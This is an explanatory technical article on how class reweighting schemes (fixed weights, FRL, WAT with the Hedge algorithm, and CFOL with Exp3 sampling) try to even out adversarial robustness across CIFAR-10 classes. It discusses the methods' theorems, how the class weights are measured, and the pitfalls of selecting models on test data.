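# Class reweighting in adversarial training: methods, limits, and the gap between training and test robustness across classes

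## What is unequal robust accuracy, and what does it mean to reweight classes?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows the network can usually alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network returns a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It protects some classes far better than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size. Under attack, the network labelled 67% of the cars correctly but only 17% of the cats. The most common remedy is class reweighting, in which the developer multiplies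 the training loss of the weak classes by a larger factor, so that errors on cats count for more than errors on cars.

### Attacks, and training against them

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true label, and $L(\theta, x, y)$ the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from $y$. Ordinary ("natural") training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss small. An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image to make the loss large. To keep the change hard to see, researchers confine $\delta$ to a set $\mathcal{S}$, usually all perturbations with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

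Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the worst permitted perturbation of each image, and the outer minimum is the training. If the whole expression were close to zero for a network, that network would resist nearly every permitted perturbation, including those from attacks not yet invented.

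Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point near the image and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, then updated $\theta$ on the perturbed images instead of the originals. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

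Those last two numbers describe the same network, so robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. It is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under the attacks the evaluator tried, and a better attack can only lower it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make results comparable. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximise different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which works without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The settings are the same for every network and dataset, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. Many papers now train with PGD and report final results under AutoAttack.

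The other widely used form of adversarial training is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Here $f(x)$ stands for the network's vector of class probabilities, and the objective has two terms:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted perturbed versions of $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty on any difference between the prediction for the clean image and the prediction for the attacked one, and it does not involve the true label at all. The factor $1/\lambda$ (many later papers write $\beta$) sets the price of robustness. With $1/\lambda = 1$, a wide residual network reached 88.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.1% under twenty-step PGD. With $1/\lambda = 6$, clean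 accuracy fell to 84.9% and robust accuracy rose to 56.6%.

### Measuring robustness one class at a time

All the accuracies quoted for these two methods are averages over the whole test set. To see what lies under the average, evaluators compute the same quantity separately for the images of each class. Let $f(x)$ now mean the label that the network returns, and number the classes $1$ to $K$. The robust error of class $k$ is

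$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,k) = \Pr\big(\exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}:\ f(x+\delta)\neq k \,\big|\, y=k\big)$$

and its robust accuracy is one minus this. When all classes have equally many test images, average robust accuracy is the plain mean of the $K$ class figures. Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest of them.

Papers on the subject also report measures of spread, such as the variance in accuracy across classes or the gap between the best and worst classes. These can mislead, because a network that misclassifies every image under attack has a spread of zero, and a method can shrink the spread by making strong classes weaker. Worst-class accuracy avoids this problem because it rises only if the weakest class improves. But it doesn't measure the other classes, so careful comparisons also report the average.

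An image can enter the robust error in two ways. The network may misclassify it with no attacker present, or it may classify the clean image correctly and fail once the attacker has changed it. Zhang and colleagues used this to split robust error into a natural and a boundary part, and Xu and colleagues applied the split to each class:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,k) = \underbrace{\Pr\big(f(x)\neq k \mid y=k\big)}_{\text{standard error}} + \underbrace{\Pr\big(f(x)=k,\ \exists\,\delta\in\mathcal{S}: f(x+\delta)\neq k \mid y=k\big)}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

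The condition $f(x)=k$ in the second term prevents double counting. This term is called "boundary error" because it counts images that lie on the correct side of the network's decision boundary but close enough for an attack to push them across it.

### The disparity on balanced data

Xu and colleagues trained one PreAct-ResNet18 naturally and another adversarially on CIFAR-10, then attacked both with PGD at radius 8/255. The table gives errors in per cent for the two classes with the highest natural error and the two with the lowest. The boundary column is robust error minus standard error.

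| Class | Standard error, natural training | Standard error, adversarial training | Boundary error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| Average of ten classes | about 7 | 15.5 | 40.9 | 56.4 |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for cats, 32.8% standard error and 82.4% robust error.) The naturally trained network had a robust error of 100% in every class, so its classes were equal only because none had any robustness. Adversarial training cut robust error by 65.7 points for cars and by 17.3 points for cats, the smallest reduction of any class. It also raised standard error by 4.3 points for cars and by 23.5 points for cats, the largest increase of any class.

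Robust error is 48.4 points higher for cats than for cars. More than half of this gap, 28.7 points, is a difference in standard error, which is the error without any attack. Adversarial training had widened that difference from 9.5 points. The other 19.7 points are a difference in boundary error. Boundary error somewhat understates how fragile the cats are, because only correctly classified images can count toward it. The attack makes the network misclassify nearly three quarters of the cats it had labeled correctly, compared with 30% of the cars.

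TRADES does not remove the problem. At $1/\lambda = 6$, Xu and colleagues measured an average robust error of 49.3% and a worst-class robust error of 77.6%. Both are lower than with PGD training, but the worst-class error is still 28 points higher than the average. They saw similar gaps on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with a larger network, with attacks under a different distance measure, and with a defence called randomized smoothing. To explain these gaps, they analysed a two-class Gaussian model, in which adversarial training moves the decision boundary towards the more scattered class.

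Xu and colleagues describe their study as the first of such unfairness under attack, and most later papers start from it. Whether it came first is less clear, because *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported the same finding on CIFAR-10, and both papers first circulated in October 2020. The two differ on one point of substance. Xu and colleagues describe the naturally trained network as having similar error in every class, whereas Benz and colleagues stress that natural training already produces a gap and that adversarial training enlarges it. The table supports either description. In percentage points, natural training leaves a small gap in standard error and adversarial training triples it. As a ratio, the cat's standard error is about six times the car's under both kinds of training.

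Benz and colleagues also compared architectures. The naturally trained networks they tested on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same profile of class accuracies (cosine similarities above 0.93), and changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule had little effect on it. The profiles of five adversarially trained ImageNet networks were just as similar. The researchers concluded that weak classes result more from the data than from the network, and suggested that a class is weak when another class looks like it, as dogs look like cats.

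In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) found a similar pattern when they scored 17 publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks class by class. The cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and the dog in the other four. Their score is a certified margin, a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label, so it is not directly comparable with accuracy under PGD. Most of the networks date from 2019 to 2021. They also report that more robust networks are more unequal. This holds for the gap between the best and worst class, but not for their normalised Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean and tends to fall as robustness grows. The network with the widest gap has a gap four times that of the network with the narrowest, but a lower Gini coefficient.

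For recent training methods, the evidence of unequal robust accuracy comes from papers that propose remedies. *TRIX* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often on cats and birds than on other classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes under both PGD training and TRADES. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still divides CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (airplane, car, horse, ship, truck) and five hard ones (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog) to check that its gains extend beyond the easy classes.

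### What "fairness" means here

Researchers call the problem "robust fairness", a name that can mislead because the groups being compared are classes, such as cats and cars. Rivas and Frank (2026) write in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* that "the relevant groups are labels, not protected attributes". Xu and colleagues define the goal, which they call equalized robustness, as a robust error that does not depend on the true label.

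In their own study, they trained classifiers on Adult Income, a table of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured demographic parity, which holds when equal shares of men and women receive a positive prediction. An attack widened the gap between the sexes in a naturally trained network by 5.6 percentage points at the strongest setting. PGD training removed about nine tenths of that increase but left the gap on unaltered records almost unchanged, at more than 18 points. Adversarial training therefore narrowed a demographic gap under attack on this dataset, while on CIFAR-10 it opened a gap between label classes. A result about one kind of parity doesn't support a claim about the other. The two overlap when the labels themselves follow social groups, and Xu and colleagues mention the case of a face identification system that protects some ethnic communities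 less than others.

For photographs of animals and vehicles, unequal robust accuracy matters for security, because an attacker will target the weak class. Benz and colleagues give the example of a driving system that is robust on average but weak on the class "human".

### The weighted objective

Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the robust risk of class $k$, the mean loss on its images after the attack:

$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big|\,y=k\Big]$$

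Reweighted adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, R_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

where $w_k$ is the class weight. If the classes are equally large, the expectation in the min-max objective is already the mean of the class risks, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k(\theta)$. Setting every $w_k$ to $1/K$ therefore gives back ordinary adversarial training exactly. In code, the developer multiplies each image's loss by $K w_y$, which equals 1 for uniform weights. Some papers accordingly normalise the weights to an average of 1 instead of a sum of 1, which only rescales the objective.

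The weights determine how much an increase in one class's risk counts against a decrease in another's. If a developer doubles the cat's weight relative to the other nine classes, the cat has a weight of 2/11 and every other class has 1/11. A change in the parameters that lowers the cat's risk by 0.1 then improves the objective even if it raises the car's risk, as long as it raises only the car's risk and by less than 0.2. Whether such changes exist, and how large they are, depends on the network and the data.

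Reweighting a class does not change the attack used in training, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change which perturbation maximises it. A developer who wants stronger attacks on cats during training has to make a separate change to the perturbation radius for that class. The weight also applies to a loss, which is a smooth substitute for the error rate, so a lower weighted loss need not mean fewer errors. In PGD training, a single weight covers both standard and boundary error. TRADES has a separate term for each, so a developer can weight them separately, as Xu and colleagues do in their remedy, Fair Robust Learning.

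Class weighting comes from work on unbalanced data. If one class has a hundred images and another has ten thousand, ordinary training in effect weights each class by its share of the data. A common correction gives rare classes larger weights in proportion to their rarity. Benz and colleagues proposed treating vulnerable classes like rare ones. But in balanced data every class has the same number of images, so the weights have to come from some measure of how badly each class is doing.

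### When the weights change, and which data set them

Static weights stay the same throughout training. For example, a developer might compute weights from the class errors of an earlier network and use them to train a new one. The objective is then one fixed function of $\theta$. Dynamic weights change during training: the developer trains for an epoch (one pass through the training images), measures performance on each class, raises the weights of the classes that lag, and repeats. Fair Robust Learning works this way, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes another dynamic scheme, worst-class adversarial training, which takes its update rule from the theory of repeated games. Dynamic weights can adapt when the network's weak classes change. Benz and colleagues saw class accuracies swing widely early in natural training and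 settle later, so a weight based on an early measurement can be out of date by the end. However, dynamic weights make the objective change during training, add a setting for how fast the weights respond, and are affected by noise in every measurement.

Either way, someone has to measure each class's error on some set of images, and there are three candidates. The training images require the least extra computation, because adversarial training already attacks all of them in every epoch (5,000 per class in CIFAR-10). But the network was fitted to these images, so its errors on them may be a poor guide to its errors on new ones.

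A validation set avoids this because its images aren't used to update the model's parameters. Xu and colleagues set aside 300 training images per class and used them to compute the class weights in Fair Robust Learning. A baseline in the same paper instead gave more weight to the class with the highest robust error on the training data. Holding out 300 images per class takes 6% of CIFAR-10's training data and requires an extra attack for every measurement. If a class's true robust accuracy is 17%, an estimate from 300 images is typically off by about two percentage points, so part of any weight update is a response to noise.

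The test set is not a legitimate source for class weights, because test images can represent the images the network will be used on after training only if nothing in the training depended on them. A developer who computes the weights from test errors, or tries twenty weight settings and reports the one with the best test score, has fitted the weights to the test set. This biases the reported accuracy upward, and worst-class accuracy is especially vulnerable because on CIFAR-10 it is measured on only the 1,000 test images of one class. If twenty settings all had a true worst-class accuracy of 17% and their measurement errors were independent, the highest measured value would average about 19%. In practice the settings share the same test images, which makes their errors similar and the bias smaller but not zero. Picking the best epoch of a single run by its worst-class test accuracy causes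 the same bias and is easier to overlook.

Rivas and Frank's experiment is a good example of keeping test data out of model selection. They split the records 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, chose every saved network by its validation results, and used the test set only for reporting. They also fixed one fairness setting for their main comparisons and said that it was not the one with the best test score.

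## How are class weights chosen from each class's accuracy or loss?

A developer needs a rule for turning each class's measured performance into a weight. The simplest is to try several fixed weights and keep the best. Dynamic schemes differ in whether they use accuracy, error or loss, and in how often and how much they adjust the weights.

### Fixed weights

In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and tested fixed weights from 0.05 to 0.25 for class 4, the cat. The other nine classes split the remaining weight equally, so the cat's weight ranged from about half to three times that of each other class. Equal weighting would give every class 0.1. Increasing the cat's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 raised worst-class robust accuracy by "23.1%" and lowered average robust accuracy by "0.09%". Increasing it further to 0.25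 lowered both.

Li and Liu don't specify whether 23.1% means percentage points or a relative increase. Elsewhere in the paper a per cent sign stands for points, but the other results make that reading unlikely here. With equal weights, the worst class of their TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 25.2% under 100-step PGD. The highest worst-class accuracy they report for this network under the same attack is 37.5%, from a dynamic scheme at its strongest setting, which lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points. To end at 37.5% or lower, a rise of 23.1 points would have to start at 14.4% or lower, and it would have to leave average accuracy almost unchanged. A relative increase, for example from 23% to about 28%, fits better. On that reading, a well-chosen fixed weight raises worst-class accuracy by around five points with little loss of average accuracy, and part of that gain only recovers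 what was lost by starting below equal weight.

The paper does not explain why both accuracies fall after 0.15. One likely reason is that worst-class accuracy is the minimum over ten classes. Once the cat class is no longer the weakest, another class sets the minimum, and each further increase in the cat's weight lowers that class's weight.

Benz and colleagues also tried fixed weights for the cat class, but with natural training, so their figures are for standard accuracy only. They left the other nine weights at 1. A weight of 10 raised cat accuracy from 83.7% to 84.1% and lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%. With a weight of 50, cat accuracy was 93.1% and overall accuracy was 80.2%, and with a weight of 100 they were 97.0% and 60.9%. Because the other weights were not reduced to compensate, a weight of 100 also made the total loss much larger. This acts like a higher learning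 rate and may explain some of the drop in overall accuracy at the extreme settings.

A developer could instead compute all ten weights from an earlier training run. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, tested this as a baseline. They trained a network adversarially, measured the robust accuracy $a_k$ of each class, and trained a second network in which they drew images of class $k$ with probability

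$$p_k = \gamma\,\frac{1}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{-a_k}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how close the probabilities stay to uniform. They took the $a_k$ from the test set, which gave the baseline an unfair advantage. Even so, worst-class robust accuracy was 21.8% with $\gamma=0.5$ and 23.3% with $\gamma=0.9$, against 23.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

This is a weak test of fixed weights, though, because the formula barely changes the class proportions. If the accuracies enter as fractions between 0 and 1, the classes have similar exponentials. With $\gamma=0.5$, a class with 23.5% accuracy in a network averaging 51.4% then makes up about 11.5% of the training images instead of 10%.

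Searching directly for the best fixed weights is impractical because there are too many combinations. Five candidate values for each of ten classes give almost ten million settings, each needing a full adversarial training run. Searching one class at a time doesn't work well either, because the weights interact. Pethick and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Tian and colleagues in which changing one class's weight improved another class's robustness.

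### Adding weight to classes below the mean

Benz and colleagues let the weights adapt during training. Every class starts with weight $\gamma_c = 1$. After each epoch they compute the accuracy $\tau_c$ of each class and the overall accuracy $\zeta$, and update

$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma_c + \alpha & \text{if } \tau_c \le \zeta \\ \gamma_c - \alpha & \text{if } \tau_c > \zeta \end{cases}$$

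with $\alpha = 0.05$. They do not state which images they use for the accuracies.

Under this rule, a class's weight changes by the same amount however far its accuracy is from the mean. A class one point below the mean gains as much weight as a class thirty points below it, and a class slightly above the mean loses weight as fast as the strongest class. The rule as printed also has no lower limit, so a class that stays above the mean reaches a weight of zero after twenty epochs and a negative weight after that, which would reward the network for getting the class wrong. In practice, its accuracy would probably drop below the mean before then, and its weight would start to rise again. The rule therefore pushes every class towards the mean, from above as well as from below.

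On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56, the worst class under attack went from more than 30 points below the average to about 15 points below it. The cat, the weakest class, gained about 7 points, while average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The fall in the average therefore accounts for more than half of the narrowing. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network's average accuracy fell less, from 78.9% to 75%, and the worst class went from about 30 points below the average to about 10 points below it.

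### Weights as penalties for broken constraints

Xu and colleagues built Fair Robust Learning (FRL) around an explicit limit on how far a class may lag. They start from the problem of minimising the overall robust error subject to two constraints for every class $i$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) \le \tau_1, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \tau_2$$

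Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the standard error and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error. Without the class index $i$, each is the average over all classes. The tolerances $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are small positive numbers. Xu and colleagues set both to 5% or both to 7%.

To control standard and boundary error separately, Xu and colleagues replace the robust error in the second constraint with the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. Each class then has two multipliers, $\phi^i_{\text{nat}}$ and $\phi^i_{\text{bdy}}$, one for each constraint, and both enter the objective as penalties:

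$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) + \sum_i \phi^i_{\text{nat}}\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \tau_1\big)^+ + \sum_i \phi^i_{\text{bdy}}\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) - \tau_2\big)^+$$

The notation $(u)^+$ means $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise, so a class within its tolerance adds no penalty. Training minimises this expression over the network's parameters and maximises it over the multipliers. This is the standard method of Lagrange multipliers for constrained problems.

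This amounts to reweighting the classes. If all $K$ classes are equally large and only the cat class violates the constraint on standard error, its standard error gets a weight of $(1-\phi)/K + \phi$, where $\phi$ is the cat class's multiplier. The standard error of every other class gets a weight of $(1-\phi)/K$, so the weights still sum to 1. With ten classes and $\phi = 0.2$, the cat class has a weight of 0.28 and each other class has a weight of 0.08.

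The algorithm begins with a network that has already gone through adversarial training and with all multipliers at zero. It then repeats three steps:

1. Measure the standard and boundary error of every class on a validation set, 300 images per class.
2. Update each multiplier in proportion to the violation, $\phi^i_{\text{nat}} \leftarrow \phi^i_{\text{nat}} + \alpha_1\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \tau_1\big)$, and likewise for the boundary error with $\alpha_2$ and $\tau_2$.
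3. Train the network with the multipliers held fixed.

Both update rates were 0.05 for the first 40 epochs, and Xu and colleagues cut them tenfold every 40 epochs after that.

The test errors of their PGD-trained network, used here only as an example, show roughly how large the updates are. The cat class had a standard error of 34.8% against an average of 15.5%, which exceeds a 5% tolerance by 14.3 points. With errors written as fractions, one update adds 0.05 × 0.143, or about 0.007, to its multiplier. The cat's boundary error was 47.9% against an average of 40.9%, only 2 points over the tolerance, so one update adds 0.001 to that multiplier. After forty updates with no improvement, the two multipliers would be about 0.29 and 0.04. The car class is below average on both errors, so its updates are negative. Because multipliers cannot fall below zero, the car gets no penalty.

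With 300 images per class, the sampling noise in the cat class's boundary error is almost 3 points, which is larger than the 2-point violation, so some updates would move the class's boundary multiplier in the wrong direction.

A class gains weight in every round while its error exceeds the average by more than the tolerance $\tau$. Once the gap is within $\tau$, the class's multiplier shrinks and can return to zero. With a large $\tau$, few classes gain weight and training stays close to ordinary, while a value near zero requires almost equal errors. The constraints are one-sided, so unlike the scheme of Benz and colleagues, they never penalize a class for being strong. A strong class can still lose accuracy when weight moves to other classes.

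A network that meets all the constraints may not exist, in which case some multipliers keep rising throughout training. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained this way still exceeded both tolerances on their test images, especially the tolerance for boundary error, so they also tried a larger perturbation radius for weak classes.

### Exponential weights

Because they could not find good weights by hand, Li and Liu let an algorithm from game theory choose them. In their method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), the network is trained to minimise the largest class loss while the weights shift towards whichever class has the highest loss. The weights come from the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997 for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are revealed only after each choice. Hedge gives every option some weight, and more to those with the highest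 total reward so far. In WAT, the options are the classes, and each class's reward is its loss.

Li and Liu set aside 300 training images per class for validation. Let $L_k(f^i)$ be the TRADES loss of class $k$ on these images after epoch $i$. In epoch $t$ the weight of class $k$ is

$$w_k^t = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_k(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp\big(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_j(f^i)\big)}$$

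The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The network then trains on the weighted sum of the class losses on the training images. The sum in the denominator starts at $j=0$ because the average loss over all classes has its own weight, in addition to the weights for the $K$ classes. All $K+1$ weights start at $1/(K+1)$.

Multiplying each old weight by $e^{\eta L}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same weights. Suppose there are three classes, $\eta = 0.5$, and the first epoch ends with the invented validation losses below. The four weights, one for each class and one for the average loss, all start at 0.25. Since the average counts every class equally, each class also receives a third of the average's weight, which the last column includes.

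| Option | Loss | $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ | New weight | Total weight of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 2.718 | 0.330 | 0.411 |
| Dog | 1.4 | 2.014 | 0.244 | 0.326 |
| Car | 0.8 | 1.492 | 0.181 | 0.263 |
| Average | 1.4 | 2.014 | 0.244 | |

Before the update, each class had a total weight of one third. If the network improves on cats in the next epoch, so that the losses are 1.6 for the cat, 1.4 for the dog and 1.2 for the car, the cat's total weight still rises, to 0.44, and the car's falls to 0.24. Hedge uses accumulated losses, so the cat keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer above the others. If all three losses were equal, the weights would stay the same, and the cat would lose its larger weight only if its loss fell below those of the other classes for a while.

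This can make the weights very unequal. The ratio between two class weights is $e^{\eta D}$, where $D$ is the difference between the two classes' accumulated losses. With $\eta = 0.1$ and losses that differ by 0.5 every epoch, the ratio doubles about every 14 epochs and is about 150 after 100 epochs, the length of Li and Liu's training runs. Benz and colleagues' weights can change by at most 0.05 per epoch.

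Li and Liu tried several values of $\eta$. Worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.7% for plain TRADES, and rose to 22.6% with $\eta = 0.01$, 30.1% with $\eta = 0.1$ and 31.1% with $\eta = 0.5$. Average robust accuracy fell from 48.6% for TRADES to 47.7%, 46.0% and 44.0% at the same settings. Raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore increased worst-class accuracy by one point but lowered the average by two.

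Li and Liu add an extra option for the average loss so that the scheme can put weight on it directly, but its effect is small. The average is never larger than the largest class loss, so the option does not change the objective of minimising the largest loss. With equally many validation images per class, the option's weight also never rises above its starting value of $1/(K+1)$, which is about 9% for CIFAR-10. This is because the exponential of the average accumulated loss is at most the average of the classes' exponentials. The weight shrinks as the class losses move apart, so the option gives strong classes a little protection early in training and less later on.

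### What Theorem 1 of WAT guarantees

Li and Liu prove a bound on the losses that WAT reaches. Their Theorem 1 assumes that all validation losses are between 0 and 1, and that for every class the average loss over the $T$ epochs is at least $1/(1-\eta)$ times the lowest loss in any epoch, for some $\eta \le 1/2$. Then

$$\max_k \min_t L_k(f^t) \;\le\; \bar{L}_w + \frac{\log(K+1)}{T\eta}$$

$\bar{L}_w$ is the weighted validation loss, summed over classes and averaged over the $T$ epochs. The second term is there because the hardest class isn't known in advance, and it shrinks as training goes on. With ten classes, 100 epochs and $\eta = 0.1$, it is 0.24, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

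The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems because the left side takes each class's lowest loss across epochs, then the highest of those values. Different classes may reach their lowest loss at different epochs, but a developer can deploy only one network. Suppose training produced two networks, A with a loss of 0.1 on cars and 0.9 on cats, and B with a loss of 0.9 on cars and 0.2 on cats. The left side is 0.2, but each network has a loss of 0.9 on one class.

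The rule that picks the final network has the same problem. The paper writes it as $\arg\max_k \min_f L_k(f)$, which strictly returns a class rather than a network. The natural reading is to find the class whose lowest loss is highest and keep the network from the epoch where that class reached its lowest loss. In the example, this selects network B, which does very badly on cars. A developer who wants a good worst class should compute each saved network's largest class loss and keep the network with the smallest one.

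The assumptions are also demanding. The TRADES loss has no upper limit, so keeping it between 0 and 1 requires rescaling, which changes the effective $\eta$. Li and Liu note that a larger $\eta$ gives a tighter bound, but it also makes the second assumption harder to meet. At $\eta = 0.5$, every class's average loss must be at least twice its best loss.

An intermediate step in the proof is more useful than the theorem itself. Before using the second assumption, the proof shows that, for every class $k$, $(1-\eta)$ times the class's average loss over all epochs is at most the right-hand side. So if a developer picks one of the $T$ networks at random, its expected loss on each class obeys this bound. The bound doesn't cover the network from the last epoch, and its right-hand side is small only if the network learns to keep the weighted loss low, which Hedge can't ensure. The theorem also applies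 only to validation images; Li and Liu have a separate bound for new data.

### Sampling weak classes more often

Pethick and colleagues proposed class focused online learning (CFOL), which changes how often images of each class appear in training and leaves each image's loss unchanged. It also aims to minimize the worst-class loss, which they describe as defending against an attacker who chooses the class as well as the perturbation.

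Hedge needs the loss of every class at every update. WAT can afford this because it updates once per epoch. CFOL updates after every training step, and measuring all classes each time would mean going through the whole dataset, so it uses Exp3, a version of Hedge that needs the loss of only the option it has just tried. One step, written for a single image, goes as follows:

1. Draw a class $y$ from the current probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, then draw a training image of that class at random.
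2. Attack the image and update the network on the result.
3. Set the estimated loss $\tilde{L}_y$ of the drawn class to the image's loss divided by $p_y$, and the estimated loss of every other class to zero.
4. Add $\eta \tilde{L}_k$ to the score $s_k$ of every class, and compute new probabilities

$$p_k = \gamma\,\frac{1}{K} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The division by $p_y$ keeps frequent classes from building up a high score only because training draws them often. If a class has a probability of 0.2, its estimate is five times the observed loss in one fifth of the steps and zero in the rest, which averages out to the true loss. (The paper prints step 4 with a minus sign, which would make hard classes rarer. Pethick and colleagues report that their method samples the hardest classes most, so the plus sign must be the one they meant.)

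The first term of the formula keeps part of the sampling uniform. With ten classes and $\gamma = 0.5$, the setting in the main experiments, each class makes up between 5% and 55% of the training images. This minimum is fixed, while the weight of the average in WAT can shrink towards zero.

Drawing class $k$ with probability $p_k$ gives the same average gradient as drawing all $K$ classes equally often and multiplying the loss on class $k$ by $K p_k$. Sampling and weighting still differ in their random noise and in how they interact with the rest of the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, the weighted version of CFOL reached 31.0% worst-class and 49.6% average robust accuracy, compared with 32.0% and 50.1% for the sampling version. Worst-class accuracy varies by about five points between repeated CFOL runs, so these results don't show that either version is better.

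Over three runs under 20-step PGD, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20.7% to 30.8% and lowered the average from 51.6% to 50.1%. Under AutoAttack, in a single comparison, the worst class rose from 12.6% to 20.7% and the average fell from 46.4% to 44.4%. A larger $\gamma$ moves the method back towards ordinary training, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ worst-class accuracy was 27.2% and the average was 51.1%. A similar method that keeps a probability for each training image instead of each class reached 23.7% in the worst class, barely above the 23.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

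Part of CFOL's gain may come from choosing when to stop training. In their main comparison, Pethick and colleagues kept the network with the best average robust accuracy on held-out images. When they instead kept the one with the best worst-class accuracy, ordinary adversarial training's worst-class accuracy rose from 23.5% to 28.6%, and its average fell from 51.4% to 49.1%. CFOL reached 32.6% in its worst class with an average of 49.4%. Selecting both methods' networks this way therefore removed about half of CFOL's original nine-point advantage in worst-class accuracy. These are single runs, and results vary enough that the exact share is uncertain, but anyone comparing reweighting schemes should check that every method used the same stopping rule.

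The gains are harder to interpret when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 4%, while average accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.2%. Each class has 100 test images, so 4% is four images.

Pethick and colleagues also prove a theorem that avoids the problem with WAT's. It bounds the worst class loss of a fixed group of networks drawn at random from the training steps, with every class's loss averaged over that same group. The bound has a leading term of $6C/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $C$ is a limit on the total training loss under any order of classes. Losses run from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if $C/T$ is below one sixth, which means the network misclassifies fewer than one in six attacked images over the course of training. They report an average error of almost one half on CIFAR-10, so for adversarial training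 at this radius, the evidence for CFOL comes from its experiments.

### The schemes side by side

Every dynamic scheme here gives more weight to classes that do badly, but the choices behind the weights are different.

| Scheme | Signal | Data source | Update interval | Form of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, Li and Liu | Which class was weakest in an earlier network | Evaluation of that network | Never | One chosen weight; the other classes share the rest |
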